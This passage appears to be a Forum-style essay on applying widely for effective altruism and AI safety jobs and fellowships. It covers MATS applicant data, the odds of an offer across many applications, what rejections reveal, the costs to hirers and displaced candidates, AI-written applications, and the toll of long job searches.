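MATS reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. It attributes most of the gap to the stages before stream review and says that streams did not view the two groups very differently. But among empirical applicants who reached stream review, streams still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants, even though the two groups had almost the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44).

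These figures do not show that reapplying improves anyone's chances. Returning applicants may have gained experience or learned to write a better application, but people who came close the first time may also be more likely to try again. If that explains the gap, it supports self-assessment, because those who returned had some idea of their chances. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they got, so its data cannot separate these explanations.

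### What twenty applications can tell a person

Suppose each application has a 3.5% chance of an offer, which is within the range for current fellowships, and the results are independent. The chance of at least one offer from 20 applications is

1 − 0.965²⁰ ≈ 51%.

Assuming that applications succeed or fail independently is optimistic, because the same weakness, such as a lack of research experience, can lead to rejection every time. Suppose half of applicants have a 7% chance with each application and the other half have no chance. The average is still 3.5%, but someone who doesn't know which half they are in has only a 38% chance of at least one offer. If one applicant in ten has a 35% chance each time and the rest have no chance, the figure falls to 10%. Sending more applications does little for someone whom every hirer would reject for the same reason, although it does protect people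 against bad luck.

A similar calculation shows how much rejections reveal. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that they are a good fit for a type of role, with a 10% chance per application, or a typical applicant with a 3.5% chance. A good fit gets rejected 90% of the time and a typical applicant 96.5% of the time. One rejection therefore changes the odds of being a good fit from 1 to 1 to

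0.90 ÷ 0.965 ≈ 0.93 to 1,

which is a probability of 48%, barely below the 50% they started with. After 20 rejections the odds are

(0.90 ÷ 0.965)²⁰ ≈ 0.25 to 1,

or a probability of about 20%. This is why Michael and Akash can treat one rejection as weak evidence and many as decent evidence without contradicting themselves. Even 20 rejections leave a one-in-five chance that the person is a good fit who has been unlucky.

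An offer is much more informative than a rejection. It would move the person from even odds to about 2.9 to 1, and it would take about 15 rejections to shift the odds as far the other way. Rejections also count for less if they share a cause unrelated to fit, such as a badly written CV that leads 20 hirers to turn the same person down.

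## When does applying widely do harm?

Hirers also have to spend time reading each application, and a successful applicant takes a place that somebody else wanted. Commenters on "Don't think, just apply! (usually)" raised both problems, and Aird answered them.

### The burden on hirers

One commenter thought the advice was right for most Forum readers but feared that a few would take it too far and flood employers with applications. They suggested researching each employer for at least 15 minutes first. Aird replied that telling people not to waste evaluators' time would mislead more often than it helped. He said a hirer with a good process can reject a clearly bad application very quickly. He agreed that 15 minutes of research often makes sense for people who know nothing about an organisation, but mainly for their own sake. Some applicants to the grantmaker EA Funds seemed not to know what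 kind of organisation it was, which wasted their own time more than the evaluators'.

The commenter answered that the effect on strong applications was a bigger problem than reading time. When many people apply, hirers have less time for the strong applications, and any filter that removes the weak ones will also remove some good ones. The commenter therefore wanted people to screen themselves out when they know something decisive that neither a CV nor a work test would show, such as an overriding reason they could never take a job in that field. Paid work tests make this more important, because a candidate who is earning money and getting encouragement has little reason to withdraw.

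Aird's minimums are a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of accepting an offer. If every applicant only just met them, a hirer would need about 500 applicants for each excellent hire. Popular AI safety organisations now get that many, and one received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Hirers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate, so a first look at 500 applications takes between 4 and 42 hours. An excellent hire may stay for years, so even 42 hours could be worthwhile.

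Many applications need less time than that. Someone who helps people find work in animal advocacy said that of more than 1,200 applications for one job, over 800 were nonsense or showed very little effort. So Aird's reply is fairly convincing about hirers' time, but less so about accuracy. A reader with 30 seconds can reject a hopeless CV but will struggle to find the one person in 50 who would be great despite an ordinary background. Such people are the ones the post is most meant to encourage. They also face strong competition. One AI safety hiring manager regularly finds at least 20 candidates per round who look ready to advance.

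The chance of accepting matters most at the end of the process. Aird argued that a 75% chance of declining only divides an application's value to the hirer by four. *When in doubt, apply* sets the corresponding 25% chance of accepting as its minimum, but Aird's own minimum is 10%, which divides the value by ten. Agarwalla also points out that an offer to someone who then declines can delay the hiring of the runner-up. She advises doubtful finalists to explain their situation to the organisation, but doesn't tell them to withdraw. A 10% chance of accepting seems fine for a first form, which takes the hirer minutes to read, but a finalist whose chance is still 10% should tell the hirer.

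Some people doubt that employers are flooded with applications. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a Forum discussion, someone from 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, said that the most applicants it had received in one round was around 500, but bet that many other important roles attract few or no Forum readers. The organisation's job board listed 715 jobs at the time, and they estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people consider themselves effective altruists. If 1,000 of those people were looking for work and each sent the post's 20 applications in a year, the average would be 28 per listed job, and lower once later vacancies are counted. People from outside the movement apply too, but this estimate suggests that crowding is worst at well-known employers.

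Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, had the opposite impression, that every new role on the job board attracts hundreds of people with top credentials. The board's manager replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the skills or background knowledge a role needs, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff. An organisation can therefore receive hundreds of applications and still leave a post empty for months, as some in AI safety do.

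### Applications written with AI

Aird assumed in a 2022 reply that bad applications look bad. Language models have made that less likely. AI safety recruiters describe CVs that match the advert too exactly to be genuine, and one met applicants who could not talk about the experience listed on their CVs.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied what happens when a well-written application no longer takes effort. They used data on coding jobs from Freelancer.com, where freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They had a language model grade how closely each proposal fitted the job, and used click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on the proposal.

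Before language models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to prefer tailored proposals, because tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, employers put much less value on tailoring, which no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

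Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about freelancers' ability from their written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The effect on AI safety hiring is probably smaller. Freelancer.com employers had little else to judge applicants by, since visible characteristics such as a freelancer's reputation on the site explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. People hiring for AI safety roles also have work tests and interviews, so most of the harm should occur at the first screen. Part of the simulated effect arose because able freelancers tended to charge more and lost jobs to cheaper ones, which cannot happen when a fellowship pays everyone the same.

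AI weakens the case for applying widely. It makes application forms quicker for everyone to fill in, so a good form does less to distinguish an applicant. That gives hirers a reason to add tests earlier, as MATS has done with its 20-minute reasoning test. If many hirers do the same, fewer openings will have the quick first stage that Michael and Akash's advice depends on.

### Taking a job from someone else

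Someone who gets a job may do less good than it appears, because another person would otherwise have done the work. 80,000 Hours promoted this idea, known as replaceability, in its early years. It used the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If other surgeons would have performed most of them anyway, the surgeon saved far fewer than 100 lives by choosing that career.

A commenter on the 2022 post thought replaceability might make applying harmful. They had done charity work for about 12 years, were fairly secure financially and expected to stay motivated without an effective altruism (EA) job. Anyone they displaced would probably need the salary and the colleagues more, and might give up on EA. In AI safety, the displaced person might go to a company that makes AI systems more powerful. The commenter concluded that people who are unusually likely to keep doing useful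 work without the job should not apply.

Aird thought this did not match how hiring works:

- The best candidate is often expected to be much better than the second.
- Runners-up often get another good offer at about the same time, and organisations sometimes help them find one.
- Some organisations hire nobody if no applicant is good enough, or hire an extra person if two are. He had seen both.

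The commenter had hired for two roles, and their experience supported both sides. One round had two clear leaders, and the organisation made offers to both. In the other, two or three candidates tied, and the commenter still had no idea whether they had chosen correctly. As far as they knew, their organisation had not been able to do much for the people it turned down.

Todd (2015) had already moved 80,000 Hours away from the argument in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, arguing that employers often leave a skilled job unfilled if their chosen candidate declines. This is less likely for a post with 20 strong candidates, and less likely still for a fellowship with a waiting list, such as MATS, where someone else will probably take a declined place. Selection there doesn't distinguish well between the stronger candidates, so the replacement may be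 about as good.

Replaceability is a better reason to be careful about accepting an offer than to avoid applying, because someone with an offer can ask the organisation what it would do if they declined. Agarwalla suggests asking this, since the organisation may have no second candidate in mind. The commenter objected that after 20 applications it would take unusual strength of mind to turn down an exciting job. They proposed considering replaceability when choosing what to apply for, giving the most weight to unusual projects that nobody else would pursue, followed by neglected roles and then jobs such as management that let an organisation take on more people. Their suggested weights, from 1,000 down to 1, are guesses, but the order is sensible.

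Another reader worried that each extra application gives a hirer another chance to pick the wrong person. They still thought the advice was the best default, because an employer can notice a bad hire, but nobody finds out about a good candidate who never applied. However, organisations can be slow to dismiss people who perform badly, even after noticing the problem.

### What a long search does to the applicant

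The career-changer who burned out while following Aird's advice eventually found a job. They volunteered at several organisations and became more selective, sorting roles by seniority and by how well the organisation suited their experience. The search took five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours. That is at least 48 applications a year, close to the 50 that Aird considers too many, so the search was much more intense than the one he recommends.

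Their rule for changing course was to pivot or give up after about 100 hours with no positive signal and no progress. They thought the right number would vary with a person's savings, free time and motivation, and with the job market. They also suggested some questions to ask at that point:

- Has any selection process given a positive signal?
- Do I have an advantage over other candidates for any of the roles I want?
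- Would another 100 or 200 hours make a real difference to my odds?
- Are there roles that fit my skills, where I simply performed badly?

If the answer is a clear no, they would change their approach, try a different kind of work or spend time building skills. They kept applying because their rejections came at later stages, from which they also learned more about their fit.

Vasco Grilo, a Forum member, suggested using such progress to estimate the chance of an offer, by dividing the share of one's applications that reached a given late stage by the number of candidates usually left at that stage. Someone who reached the final round in 2 of 20 applications, with about four finalists each time, would estimate their chance at 2/20 × 1/4 = 2.5%. Two final rounds are too few for a precise figure, but they are better evidence than a general feeling of failure.

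Aird gave a simpler rule to someone who had applied for about nine roles at one company and received six rejections. He said that more than five rejections from one organisation, or for one type of role, is probably enough reason to apply to plenty of other things. He was much less concerned that the person might be annoying the recruiters.

Long runs of rejection are common. Avila (2024), in *On failing to get EA jobs*, listed 14 unsuccessful applications for jobs, fellowships and grants, mostly related to AI safety, including GovAI's summer fellowship and the Horizon Junior Fellowship. If each application had a 3.5% chance of success, 61% of people who made 14 would be rejected every time, so the list is weak evidence about Avila's ability. Another applicant estimated that 20 selection processes had taken seven to eight weeks of full-time work, or about twice that including the time spent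 searching and deciding where to apply. Only four of the 20 organisations paid for any of the work.

The distress can outlast the search. One commenter on the 2022 post still felt ashamed of rejections from more than five years earlier. Another had feared that friends would look down on them, but found that the friends had been rejected too. The second commenter had also once spent months preparing for an interview that never took place, the kind of early investment the post warns against. A therapist who works with people in effective altruism observes that rejection hurts especially when people see the job as a way to do a lot of good.

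guneyulasturker (2025), in *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?*, tells discouraged readers that 30 rejections are very weak evidence that they can't do good through their careers, and that landing a job typically takes 100 to 200 applications. Tristan Katz replied there that nobody should send that many, because they could not put enough effort into each one and would probably have almost no chance at many of them. He suspected that rules requiring unemployed people to apply for jobs inflate the figure. Anyone who takes 200 as a target will go far beyond Aird's advice.

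The advice sometimes requires withdrawing partway, which can also be hard. One reader said they hate disappointing people, so they might drop out too late or stay in until the final stage. Aird assured them that hirers are often happy with speculative applications, but the reader already believed this and still felt the aversion. People who know this about themselves have reason to be more selective about starting applications, because each one is a larger commitment for them than the post assumes.

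### Where to check or ask before applying

Employers may be flexible about start dates and qualifications, as Aird expects, but they usually cannot waive legal requirements. US federal agencies reserve most civil-service jobs for citizens, and work with classified material requires a security clearance, which non-citizens can rarely get. British clearances usually require several years' residence in the UK. Think tanks have more freedom in whom they hire but may be unable to sponsor a visa.

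A five-minute eligibility check before a two-hour application is worthwhile if the chance of finding a fixed barrier is above about 4%, which is the time the check takes divided by the time the application takes. Someone applying for a government post in another country should nearly always check. Location can also matter at AI safety organisations, since some hold in-person work tests lasting several days, which are difficult for candidates who need visas or can't take time off work.

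It is harder to tell whether a lack of contacts will count against an applicant. *The Curse of Not Being Seen*, a Forum post, argues that when two candidates look similar on paper, hirers find it easier to trust the one who lives nearby or whom they have seen around. Geraldine, who had more than nine years' experience outside effective altruism, made a similar point in reply to guneyulasturker. She had the impression that organisations prefer people who developed professionally within the movement, but said she was going only on a feeling and casual looks at staff pages. If she is right, a few conversations with people in the field may help an outsider more than applying for another role, because the contacts can also help with later applications.

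Experienced people have a further reason to talk to someone before applying. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small AI safety team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer did not know their earlier work. Several organisations admit they find it hard to interpret credentials from other fields, and many candidates don't know what evidence would persuade them. Someone with more than 20 years in public health heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI work.

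An applicant can send a short email to ask how many stages there are and whether the hirer values their background. This is a good use of half an hour before an eight-month process, but for a two-hour form it would be the needless deliberation that Michael and Akash warn against.

### What hirers could change

Employers could reduce these harms more easily than applicants can. One reader of the 2022 post suggested that employers collect even basic information only from people who pass the first screen. In a Forum post, Amber Dawn complained that the time estimates on EA application forms are often far too low, and said that anything written from scratch should count as at least an hour. Accurate estimates would help people judge quickly whether to apply. But shorter forms would probably bring in more applications, including more written by AI, so they work best with a quick test that is hard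 to complete with a language model.

Organisations could also recruit jointly or keep a common list of people who have passed a test, so that one strong work test could count towards several jobs. In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, the original poster asked why an organisation that knows of a competent person with relevant experience should run a full hiring round. A hiring manager replied that candidates from a directory still have to be screened for each job, and that personal networks favour people who resemble those already in them. A shared list that anyone could join by passing a test would avoid part of that problem.

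A technology professional described how large companies hire faster, by making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. This would save employers and candidates months of work. But if Aird is right that the best candidate is often much better than the next, an employer who hires the first adequate one may miss someone much better. The method suits jobs where performance varies little, or where leaving the post empty does serious damage.

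Better feedback would help people decide when to stop. Nathan (2024) explains in *Why you might be getting rejected from (junior) operations jobs* that most recruiters are unlikely to give feedback, partly because they have so many candidates, so people are rejected repeatedly without knowing why. At least one AI safety organisation has tried sending everyone rejected at the same stage the common reasons for rejection, which takes little more work for 600 people than for six. Even general comments can reveal a fault that affects every application. The person with six rejections from one company later learned that their CV was too generic and lacked measurable achievements.
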